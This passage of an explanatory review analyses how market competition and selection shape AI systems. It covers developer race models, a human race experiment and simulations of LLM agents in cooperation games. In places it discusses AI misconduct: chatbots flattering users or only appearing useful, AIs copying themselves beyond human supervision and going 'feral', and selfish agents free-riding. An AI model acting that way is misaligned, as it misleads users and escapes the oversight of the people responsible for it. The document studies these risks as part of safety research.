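Hendrycks has therefore not shown that an ordinary market would produce AIs that crave survival and dominance. He has a stronger case that competing developers may drop a constraint they would all prefer to keep, since this can happen even when people make every decision. In their reply, Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to expect AIs that suit whoever buys or deploys them. They give much less reason to expect that features protecting other people will last, but they did not set out to answer that question.

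### Two meanings of altruism

Early replies to Hendrycks also questioned his use of the word "altruism", which can mean two things. Evolutionary altruism, the kind that puzzled biologists, is helping others in a way that lowers one's own success. Functional altruism is helping out of concern for others, whatever the effect on one's own success. Parents who look after a child out of love are functional altruists but not evolutionary ones, because they are also spreading their own genes. Sterile ants help their colony, presumably without caring about anyone, so they are altruists only in the evolutionary sense.

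Selection within a group works against evolutionary altruism, but it does not necessarily work against AIs that help people. People tend to keep and copy AIs that help them, so being helpful may make an AI spread. The table applies this distinction between altruism and helpfulness to four kinds of behaviour.

| What the AI model does | Who gains or loses | Likely effect on adoption share |
|---|---|---|
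| Answers accurately | The user gains | Rises, if users can tell |
| Flatters the user | The user enjoys it but may suffer later | Rises, at least until users notice the harm |
| Does a job more cheaply than a worker | The employer gains and the worker loses | Rises |
| Refuses to help with fraud | Possible victims gain | Falls, unless buyers or the law reward refusals |

Accuracy and refusal both help people, but only the refusal is altruism in the evolutionary sense, because it loses users. Hendrycks's case against altruism therefore applies to safety features that drive users away, not to helpfulness in general.

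Training a model to be considerate towards its users might also make it considerate towards people those users could harm, much as human kindness extends to animals that can never repay it. If the two traits were linked, a developer could not remove the model's refusals of harmful requests without making it less helpful. This would protect strangers only until someone found a way to separate the traits.

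*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) largely agrees with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that selection for usefulness gives AIs no reason to want to dominate humanity. But it expects AIs to become sycophantic, and warns that a chatbot may confirm a user's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Hendrycks had made a similar prediction, noting that an AI can spread by only appearing useful. If users prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, their choices may therefore fail to preserve even the safety features that benefit them.

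### If people lost control of copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. Boudry reports that Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich, who had worried more about AI from the start, became less concerned about evolution but remained concerned about other risks.

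Boudry and Friederich argue that even feral AIs might not undergo blind selection, because intelligent machines could plan their own successors. But if several AIs did this, the ones whose designs spread fastest would still gain share. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* makes a first attempt to adapt the mathematics of biological evolution to this situation, in which the traits of future AIs depend partly on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants.

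Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), which discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They argue that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

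Open-weight models fall somewhere between natural selection and selective breeding. People still decide which ones to copy and alter, but no single breeder can stop a variant from spreading. Boudry and Friederich describe house cats as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. With open-weight models, control is limited instead because thousands of people do the breeding, each with different aims.

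Neither side measured how strong selection on AI is. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticised Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments when biology and economics offer plenty of formal models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which humans can restore AI lineages, so benefiting humans insures those lineages against environmental risks. Selection can then favour a mixture of behaviour that helps humans and behaviour that serves the AIs, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone.

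The insurance works only if AIs depend enough on human help and people direct that help accurately towards the AIs that benefit them. Below a minimum level of accuracy, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even when AIs cannot recover without humans. Hendrycks stressed dependence in his discussion of reciprocity. The need for accuracy is a separate obstacle, and it exists in today's market, where buyers often cannot tell a careful variant from a less careful one.

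## Formal models of competing developers, and a test with human players

Hendrycks predicted that competing developers would drop safety measures they would all prefer to keep, but he did not calculate when this would happen. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to calculate this in *To regulate or not*, using a formal model of a race between AI developers. They had little data on real races, so they asked which practices would spread if developers tended to copy others who earned more.

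### The race game

In the basic version, two developers compete for a large prize, B, which goes to the first to complete W steps of development. If they finish together, they share it. In each round, both choose between a safe and an unsafe move. A safe move costs c and takes the developer one step forward. An unsafe move avoids that cost and takes the developer s steps forward, where s is greater than 1, so a developer that always plays unsafe needs only W/s rounds. Each round also brings a smaller benefit, b, and the faster developer gets more of it.

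A developer that plays unsafe in every round has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that plays unsafe half the time has a probability of p/2. In each round, others may also discover an unsafe move, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues allowed three strategies. A developer can always play safe, always play unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting with a safe move and then copying its rival's previous move.

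The model follows a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching follows the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula of the same shape in physics:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β sets the strength of selection. When β is zero, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another regardless of what either earns, and at high values developers almost always copy whoever earns more. Han and colleagues used 0.1, which gives a developer an 88% chance of copying one that earns 20 more than it does and a 12% chance of copying one that earns 20 less. The rule is an exact form of payoff-biased imitation that allows mistakes. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy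 disappears permanently.

### Three regions of risk

Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps and unsafe moves are 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and share the prize, so each earns 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish after about 67 rounds. Each would earn 75 per round if nothing went wrong, or 75 × (1 − p) once we allow for setbacks. An unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 150 × (1 − p) per round, while the safe one gets nothing. (These figures leave out b and c, which are tiny next to the prize.)

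| Average prize money per round | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Safe, when half of all rivals are safe | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Unsafe, when half of all rivals are safe | 90 | 45 | 11.25 |

When the risk is 0.2, unsafe play earns more in a mixed population, so it spreads. Developers also do better when everyone plays unsafe (60 each) than when everyone plays safe (50 each), because they reach the prize sooner. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone, which covers every risk below 1 − 1/s (0.33 when s is 1.5).

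At 0.6, developers would earn 50 each if all played safe and 30 if all played unsafe. But in a mixed population, unsafe developers earn 45 and safe ones earn 25, so under the Fermi rule a safe developer has an 88% chance of copying an unsafe one. This value falls in the dilemma zone, where imitation leads developers to an outcome worse for all of them. The zone runs from 0.33 to 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

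In the compliance zone, above 0.78, setbacks are so frequent that safe play earns more in a mixed population and spreads without outside help.

Both borders of the dilemma zone rise when cutting corners saves more time. If unsafe moves were three times as fast as safe ones, the zone would run from 0.67 to 0.89. Conditionally safe developers do not change the borders in a short race, because their rival already has a lead by the time they respond to an unsafe opening move.

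In a long race, earnings in each round matter more because the prize is distant. Han and colleagues set the benefit at 4 per round and the cost of safety at 1. Before setbacks, two safe developers then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If nobody discovers unsafe moves, developers do better with universal safety once the risk of a setback, p, exceeds 0.5. A strategy of always playing safe needs a risk of about 0.64 to spread, but a conditionally safe strategy needs only about 0.5, because an unsafe rival gains for just one round before facing retaliation. Reciprocity can therefore almost eliminate the dilemma in a long race. A market with frequent releases and no decisive winner would resemble this version more than a short race for a single prize.

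### Who bears the setback

In this game, p is a risk to the developer's own earnings. Safety gives the developer a private benefit, and the three zones describe how large that benefit must be for safe play to spread. Han and colleagues also let setbacks harm other developers in the race and found the same zones, but they did not include harm to people outside the race. When they report that unsafe play raises social welfare in the innovation zone, they mean the average payoff of the developers.

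Harm to outsiders could reverse that judgement. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers together earn 20 more per round than two safe ones. If each setback also did the public harm worth more than a third of the prize, the harm would outweigh that gain. Developers would earn no less, so unsafe play would spread as before. The calculation also ignores any benefit outsiders may get from having the technology sooner.

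In the model, safety features that protect only third parties are the least likely to survive. A developer that drops refusals of harmful requests may face almost no setback of its own, which puts p close to zero. Unsafe play then spreads and leaves developers as a group better off, so they face no dilemma and have little reason to ask for regulation. Private risk is more often high for failures that would also ruin the company, such as a product that keeps destroying its customers' data.

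### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

At a risk of 0.6, unsafe developers earn 20 more per round than safe ones in the mixed population. An expected fine of more than 20 per round would lead developers to copy the safe ones instead of the unsafe ones, and so would a reward of the same size for playing safe. At a risk of 0.2, the expected fine would have to exceed 65. If that fine worked, developers would earn 50 per round instead of 60.

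In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and colleagues found that punishment can slow unsafe developers but can also hold back useful innovation, whereas rewards avoid this problem in several of the cases they examined. Their warning about over-regulation makes most sense when the developers bear the risk. If outsiders bear it, a fine that lowers developers' earnings may still be worthwhile.

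Developers can also make binding promises. Suppose those who sign an agreement play safe against other signatories and unsafe against everyone else. When the risk, p, is 0.6, a signatory earns 50 against another signatory and 30 against a developer that refused to sign. Those who refuse earn 30 against anyone, so signing spreads. Signing is also the better choice whenever p is above 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma zone. Below 0.33, developers prefer to race unsafely, so they have no reason to sign.

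A signatory that cheats an honest partner earns 60 instead of 50, so the penalty for breaking such a promise must exceed 10 per round. Signatories must also be able to detect cheating. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by the same group, similarly found that pledges led to good outcomes in every short race the researchers considered, as long as other developers or an institution punished those who broke them.

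The basic game treats all developers as equally influential. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) instead placed developers in networks where a few had far more connections than the rest. They found that this reduced the conflict between private and collective interests. A regulator could then influence the whole population by focusing on the few well-connected developers.

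Regulators have their own interests, since checking products takes money and effort. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi and colleagues modelled users, AI creators and regulators as three populations that each copy successful behaviour. Careful development lasted only when regulators had a reason to do their job. One solution was for governments to reward effective regulators, which helped as long as the AI was not too risky for users. Another was for users to trust AI only when they saw that its regulator was effective, which worked if regulation was not too expensive. The second solution depends on users protecting themselves by refusing to use the product, which a fraud victim who was never a user cannot do.

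### Releasing early or waiting for a rival's trial

A developer that delays a release can learn from what happens to its competitors. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modeled this with two firms and two periods. Each firm's product may be unsafe, and the two risks are related because many AI systems rely on similar underlying models. A firm that releases in the first period finds out whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits can run a private test, which catches some unsafe products and never flags a safe one. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

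Two examples show how competition can push firms in opposite directions. In both, a safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. Firms that release together split these amounts. The two products are either both safe or both unsafe.

- In the first example, the chance that they are unsafe is 55%, tests catch every unsafe product, and an early firm keeps 80% of the market.
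- In the second, the chance is 60%, tests catch three quarters of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market.

| Expected profit per firm | Strong advantage, perfect tests | Weak advantage, imperfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.175 | 0.100 |
| Both wait | 0.225 | 0.069 |
| Releases early alone | 0.260 | 0.040 |
| Waits while the rival releases | 0.090 | 0.160 |

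With perfect tests, the two firms would earn the most in total if both waited. But each earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and end up with 0.175 instead of 0.225. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If a firm that released early alone kept only 65% of the market, it would be stable for both to wait or for both to release early. Firms might then release early only because they feared missing out.

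When tests are imperfect and the first-mover advantage is weak, the firms wait, even though they would earn more by releasing together. Each hopes the other will release first, because a firm that waits while its rival releases learns whether its own product is safe and earns 0.160 without taking any risk. This free riding on information leads to fewer early releases than would be best for the firms.

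That delay might be good for society as a whole. In the second example, it is if an unsafe product does more than about 1.2 times as much harm in a period as a safe one does good. Unlike most of the other models discussed here, Choi and colleagues' model separates the total harm to society from the part that the firm pays as liability. In their model, a monopolist releases at the right time only if its liability equals total harm divided by one plus the benefit to consumers, with all three measured relative to the firm's profit from a safe product. If the harm is 10 and consumers gain as much as the firm does, liability should be 5. If liability is lower, the monopolist releases too readily.

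Setting liability correctly is not enough when two firms compete, because the first-mover advantage still gives them a reason to release early. More similar technologies can make this worse. In the example with perfect tests, if one firm's product is safe, so is the other's. Each firm can therefore expect a competitor later, so its best choice is to release early. If the two risks were unrelated, it would also be stable for both firms to wait. Choi and colleagues suggest that governments may need to regulate risky releases directly, as the EU's AI Act does.

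All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. If it cannot, early release loses much of its value as an experiment. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in roughly this position because it cannot recall the copies.

### The number of competitors

The dilemma zone in the race game widens with more developers. Its lower border stays at 0.33 when s is 1.5, because the prize is divided among the same number of developers whether all play safe or all play unsafe. Its upper border rises from 0.78 to about 0.94 when each race has five developers instead of two and every mix of safe and unsafe rivals is equally likely. A safe developer now needs all four rivals to be safe too, while an unsafe one can win outright or share the prize with the other unsafe developers.

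Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more competitors make a race more dangerous, though by a different mechanism. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe would hit every firm, whichever one caused it.

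If the industry has a fixed amount of resources, dividing it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each firm keeps racing even though it expects to lose more than it gains from AGI. Dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. These executives may also support regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep up.

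Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always speeds up AGI. Below the critical number of firms, they also use the extra resources to make AGI safer, while above it the risk of catastrophe rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in some combination of fewer competitors, binding commitments and a cautious public project. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

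Economic models differ on whether more competitors make matters worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which presents the earlier model, found that danger comes from having at least two competitors, but that adding more reduces recklessness. Players in this model choose how far to push a dangerous activity, and all of them may perish if they cross an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable. Polborn worked on both models, so the contrast reflects their assumptions. In the later model, firms can spend on safety as well as speed, and dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms weakens their safety spending. The predicted effect of another AI company therefore depends on which model fits the industry better.

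### Stopping when a rival stops

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked why firms with that preference might still fail to stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. A firm that stops still profits from what it has already built. As the more advanced firm moves forward, it may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good.

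Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 10% if its rival stopped. The firm gains from continuing as long as the chance of disaster that year is below about 10%. Once the risk is higher, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. When both firms can see immediately whether the other has stopped, they never go beyond that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. Competing firms may still develop the technology further than a monopolist would.

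The firms in this example accept a 10% chance of disaster for 10% more profit because they count only their own losses. If the disaster also killed people or destroyed other companies, society would want them to stop much earlier. Perfect observation solves the firms' coordination problem, but it doesn't make them count losses to others.

Slow detection hurts even the firms. If a stop takes too long to detect, a firm that stops may fall behind its rival for years, so both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection prevents this, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that the resulting delay is at most roughly proportional to the average time it takes to detect a stop.

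Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop racing, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh studied this in a case where both firms would prefer to stop at once if the other did. With little trust, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, the first improvements in monitoring can do harm, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first.

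### A race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In each round, a safe move advanced a participant by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. A safe move earned 1 unit if the opponent also played safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe move earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one. These round payoffs are the same as in the long version of the race game.

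Every race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A participant who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that participant had played unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

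Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected less unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. Instead, unsafe play was equally common at both levels, and a separate test of risk preferences did not predict who played unsafe. The researchers later added the 10% group because their formal model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis of later rounds.

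That analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. It was exploratory, because the researchers chose what to look for after seeing their predictions fail. Most clearly, participants responded to their opponents. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the participant would play unsafe next by 1.8 to 1.9. Participants who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

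The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had made safe moves, each additional step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant without adjusting for each participant's first move. The estimates also suggest that people who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent were slightly more likely to play unsafe again when they were ahead.

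Besides fear of losing, participants who were behind had a financial reason to play unsafe. Only winners and people who tied could suffer a setback, so a participant with no hope of catching up could play unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 units more in each round. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but their design cannot fully separate that fear from the financial incentive.

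### Do the results fit the three zones?

The experiment used a different game from the original race, although its maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90% appear to match the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. In the original race, unsafe developers reach the prize sooner, which is why, when the risk is low, developers can do best if they all play unsafe. In the experiment, the race ended at random and speed affected only who won.

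The zones therefore need recalculating. Over an average race of nine rounds, two participants who always played safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always played unsafe would each earn 68 before setbacks. A participant who always played unsafe against an always-safe opponent would earn 121.6 before setbacks, and the opponent would earn 5.4. With these payoffs, the dilemma zone covers maximum risks from about 0.13 to 0.66, instead of 0.33 to 0.78. The three groups still fall into three different zones, though 10% is now close to the border at 0.13.

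Safe play was not much more common in the 90% group than in the 60% group, although the zones predict that it should have been. One likely reason is that the zones are based on comparing developers that always play safe with developers that always play unsafe, while participants could mix the two. A participant who plays unsafe once in nine rounds against someone who always plays safe wins the race. Even in the 90% group, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the participant's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. In the 60% group the expected payoff is about 103, so playing unsafe once was almost equally tempting in both groups.

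The same temptation exists in the original game, where risk also rises with the share of unsafe moves. Even if constant unsafe play is very risky, players may therefore still make just enough unsafe moves to win. Real developers can also skip a single test without abandoning safety, and their rivals may do the same. The experiment cannot show how often that happens, since real races last longer and involve more companies, which also face regulators and public criticism. It also left out any harm to third parties.

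Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of their experiment, adding a strategy that starts with an unsafe move and then copies the opponent. The model reproduced the general pattern of results, including the small difference between the 60% and 90% groups. But it fit best with very weak selection (β = 0.01). At that strength, the Fermi rule gives someone a 62% chance of copying a person who earns 50 units more, not much above the 50% chance if earnings had no effect. With strong selection, the model predicted that conditionally safe play would dominate in the 90% group, but the participants did not behave that way.

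The experiment provides better evidence about retaliation than about market selection. Each participant responded to the moves of a single opponent. Participants could not copy the highest earners in a population of companies, which is how less careful practices spread in the race game.

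## Simulated users who copy successful AI agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated the copying that the race experiment left out. Each of 512 simulated users had an AI agent play games against other users' agents. A user's setup was an AI model and an instruction to be collective or selfish, and users tended to copy the setups of higher-scoring peers. After 2,000 generations of copying, selfish users were a large majority wherever agents played in groups of 64. In groups of four, the outcome depended on the game.

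The researchers were thinking of assistants that share an online service but cannot negotiate. If each assistant sends as many requests as its user could want, the service slows down for everyone.

### The three games

In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it. The game multiplies all contributions by k and divides the result equally among the n players, including those who kept their unit:

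payoff = k × (number of contributors) / n, plus 1 if the player kept its unit

Willis and colleagues set k at 2. In a group of four, everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contribution returns 0.5 (2/4) to the player who makes it, so each player gains 0.5 by keeping its unit. In a group of 64, a contribution returns about 0.03, so a player gains about 0.97 by keeping its unit.

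In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units in any round where at least half the group contributes. A player who doesn't contribute also keeps 1 unit, whether or not the group reaches that threshold. The group earns the most when exactly half its members contribute.

The third game involves a common pool, such as a forest that grows back after logging. A restrained player takes half as much as an intensive one. If everyone shows restraint, the stock recovers fully each round, but if everyone takes the intensive amount in the first round, nothing is left to grow back. A single intensive player reduces a full stock to 84% by the next round in a group of four, but only to 99% in a group of 64.

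### Strategies and copying

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. Each model described a strategy in plain language, then turned it into a short computer program. The researchers collected 512 programs for every combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in all. They also used synonyms such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic" to avoid depending on one word.

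The programs never changed, but they could react to how many opponents had cooperated in earlier rounds. A typical collective program from GPT contributed in the first round and kept contributing as long as at least half the group had done so in the previous round. A typical selfish program from GPT kept its unit in the first and last rounds, and contributed in between only after most opponents had repeatedly contributed.

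In each generation, every user's agent played at least four games of 20 rounds in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared earnings with one random peer and copied that peer's setup with a probability set by the Fermi rule. Even a user with the lowest possible earnings had only a 73% chance of copying one with the highest. If the peer earned more by a tenth of the possible range, the chance was 52.5%, compared with 50% for equal earnings. Such a gap gives the higher-earning setup an advantage of about 5% per generation, which adds up over many generations, as in the earlier example of two variants.

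A user who copied a peer adopted the peer's model and instruction but not the peer's program. The user instead drew a new program at random from those written for that combination, so an unusually good program could not spread by itself. Each generation, every user also had a 0.25% chance of randomly changing instruction and the same chance of randomly changing model.

Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty, switching costs and any preference unrelated to earnings. As in the earlier market example, collective users who never switched would limit how far the collective share could fall.

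### Results by group size

The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations. Welfare is the total earned by all players, on a scale where 0% is the lowest total possible in the game and 100% the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
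| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If users had copied one another regardless of earnings, the collective share would have averaged 50%, because the random changes favour neither instruction. Five of the six results are below 50%. In the public goods game, selection worked against collective users even in groups of four, though much less than in groups of 64.

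The exception is the common pool game in groups of four, at 56%, where users selected for a particular model more than for a particular instruction. Gemini users made up 84% of the population (43% collective and 41% selfish). When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the collective share fell to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Gemini's selfish programs had taken over, and they preserved the stock well in small groups.

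The public goods results also show that an agent's instruction can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In that game, the welfare score equals the share of moves that were contributions. In groups of four, 65% of moves were contributions although only 40% of users were collective, so selfish agents must have contributed in more than 40% of their moves, even if collective agents always contributed. In groups of 64, 11% of users were collective but only 4% of moves were contributions, so most of the collective agents' moves were not contributions.

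In the collective risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody contributed would have a welfare score of 24%, so the score of 23% does not indicate that any cooperation remained. A group scores lowest when it falls one contributor short of the threshold, because 31 players then contribute without any benefit.

### Did group selection help the small groups?

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept the collective share higher in two of the games with groups of four. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective users, and such groups may outearn the others. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be all collective, and practically no groups of 64 will be.

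Random grouping favours a costly contribution only if its benefit times assortment exceeds its cost. In the public goods game, a contribution costs 1 and creates a total benefit of 2. Assortment in random groups of four is about 1/4, so benefit times assortment is about 0.5, which is less than the cost. Agents that always contributed would therefore decline relative to agents that never did, even in groups of four. Willis and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their payoffs.

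Conditional strategies can do better. Suppose some agents contribute in the first round and then continue only if all their opponents contributed in the previous round, while the rest never contribute. In a group of four conditional agents, each earns 40 units over 20 rounds. If a free rider replaces one of them, contributions stop after the first round, and the free rider earns 21.5 units while the others earn 20.5 each.

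A conditional agent therefore risks only 0.5 units per game, its net loss from one contribution, and gains 19 units if the other three agents in its group are also conditional. In randomly formed groups of four, conditional agents earn more on average than free riders once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, the threshold is about 95%, because a single free rider ends cooperation.

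Selection between groups still matters in this example because the free rider earns one unit more than anyone else in a mixed group. But small groups preserve cooperation only because contributors stop contributing when others don't contribute. In the simulation, Gemini's collective programs came closest to this strict rule. Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing as long as one opponent did, which lets a free rider in a group of four earn 2.5 per round while the others earn 1.5. This mixture of strict and lenient programs may be why the collective share settled at 40%, between the extremes.

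Willis and colleagues had chosen four games per generation partly because luck in the choice of partners still affects earnings over so few games, creating differences that group selection can act on. When they raised the number to 16, much of that luck averaged out, but the collective shares in groups of four barely changed, to 40%, 19% and 54%. Evidently, lucky partners did not sustain cooperation. The results depend on each setup's average earnings, which conditional strategies can change.

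The other two games fit this account. In the common pool game, an agent that always takes the larger amount while its three partners show restraint earns only 15% more over 20 rounds than if it had shown restraint too, because it depletes its own supply. In a group of 64, it earns 97% more. In the collective risk game, a contribution helps the player who makes it only when it completes the required half. If the other three players in a group of four contribute independently, that happens at most four times in nine, so a contribution that costs 1 returns at most 0.89 on average. This may explain why collective users did badly in this game even in small groups.

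### One group or many

Population size matters as well as group size. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a different collective-risk game directly instead of writing programs to play it. Six players began with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, there was a known probability that a disaster would wipe out everyone's savings.

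The researchers measured what each model earned in groups with different mixes of models, then calculated which model would prevail if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six agents that all played in one group, selection favoured Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. In a population of 30 agents that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as long as the probability of disaster was 50% or 90%. Gemini contributed exactly its fair share of 20 units.

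A group with five Gemini players who pay 20 units each and one Qwen player who pays 18 collects 118 units and misses the target. If the probability of disaster is 90%, the Gemini players can expect to keep 2 units each and the Qwen player 2.2. If everyone had paid 20, each player would have kept 20. Qwen therefore earns far less than it could have, but still more than the other players in its group, and only that comparison matters when the population is a single group. When there are other groups to copy from, agents can see that groups without Qwen do far better.

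The population had only one group, so the Price equation has no between-group term here and selection acted only within the group. This selection made groups much less successful. At 90% risk, groups made up of a single model would reach the target in 47% of games when weighting each model by its long-run share in the six-agent population, compared with 76% when weighting all five models equally. However, the winning model changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.

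Four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although doing so could only lower their earnings. When the researchers told the agents that only their own payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell sharply for three of those four. Selection in this study therefore acted mostly on fixed habits. A developer might change such a habit unintentionally by retraining a model for another purpose.

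### When agents can see who cooperated

Agents in Willis and colleagues' games knew how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not choose to help only cooperators. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had already studied agents that could. Twelve agents met in pairs, never with the same partner twice, and one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice as much. The donor could see what its partner had given to another agent in the previous round, and some earlier history. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

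Over ten generations, donations rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in populations of GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend in populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Reputation can produce assortment, because generous agents receive more from others who reward generosity. Cooperation grew less in the Claude populations when donors saw only their partner's last move.

Even Claude's success depended on how much its first generation gave. That generation gave away an average of between 50% and 54% of its resources in the three runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but one would be consistent with the public goods game, where conditional strategies need a minimum share of cooperators before they can spread.

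Selection may not have caused the rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so donations might have moved in the same directions even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, and Pilgrim and colleagues included a version of their market without selection for this reason. Every population in the donation game also used a single model, so the experiment could not show whether a generous model would survive beside a selfish one.

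Other simulations also give different results on whether selfish agents win. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap and expensive restaurant meals and copied others in pairs. When the researchers set no explicit values for punishment, agents that ordered the expensive meals took over by the second iteration. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated a society of hunter-gatherers, in which selfish agents did badly and those who helped one another survived. Those agents could remember what had happened to them, and their survival depended heavily on mutual help. Many AI products operate in conditions less favourable to cooperation, because a user's assistant may never learn whose assistant slowed down the service.

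### Models that reason their way to free riding

In the simulations so far, free riding spread mostly because selfish agents earned more. But some models free-ride from the start. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a 15-round public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents could also join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish one another.

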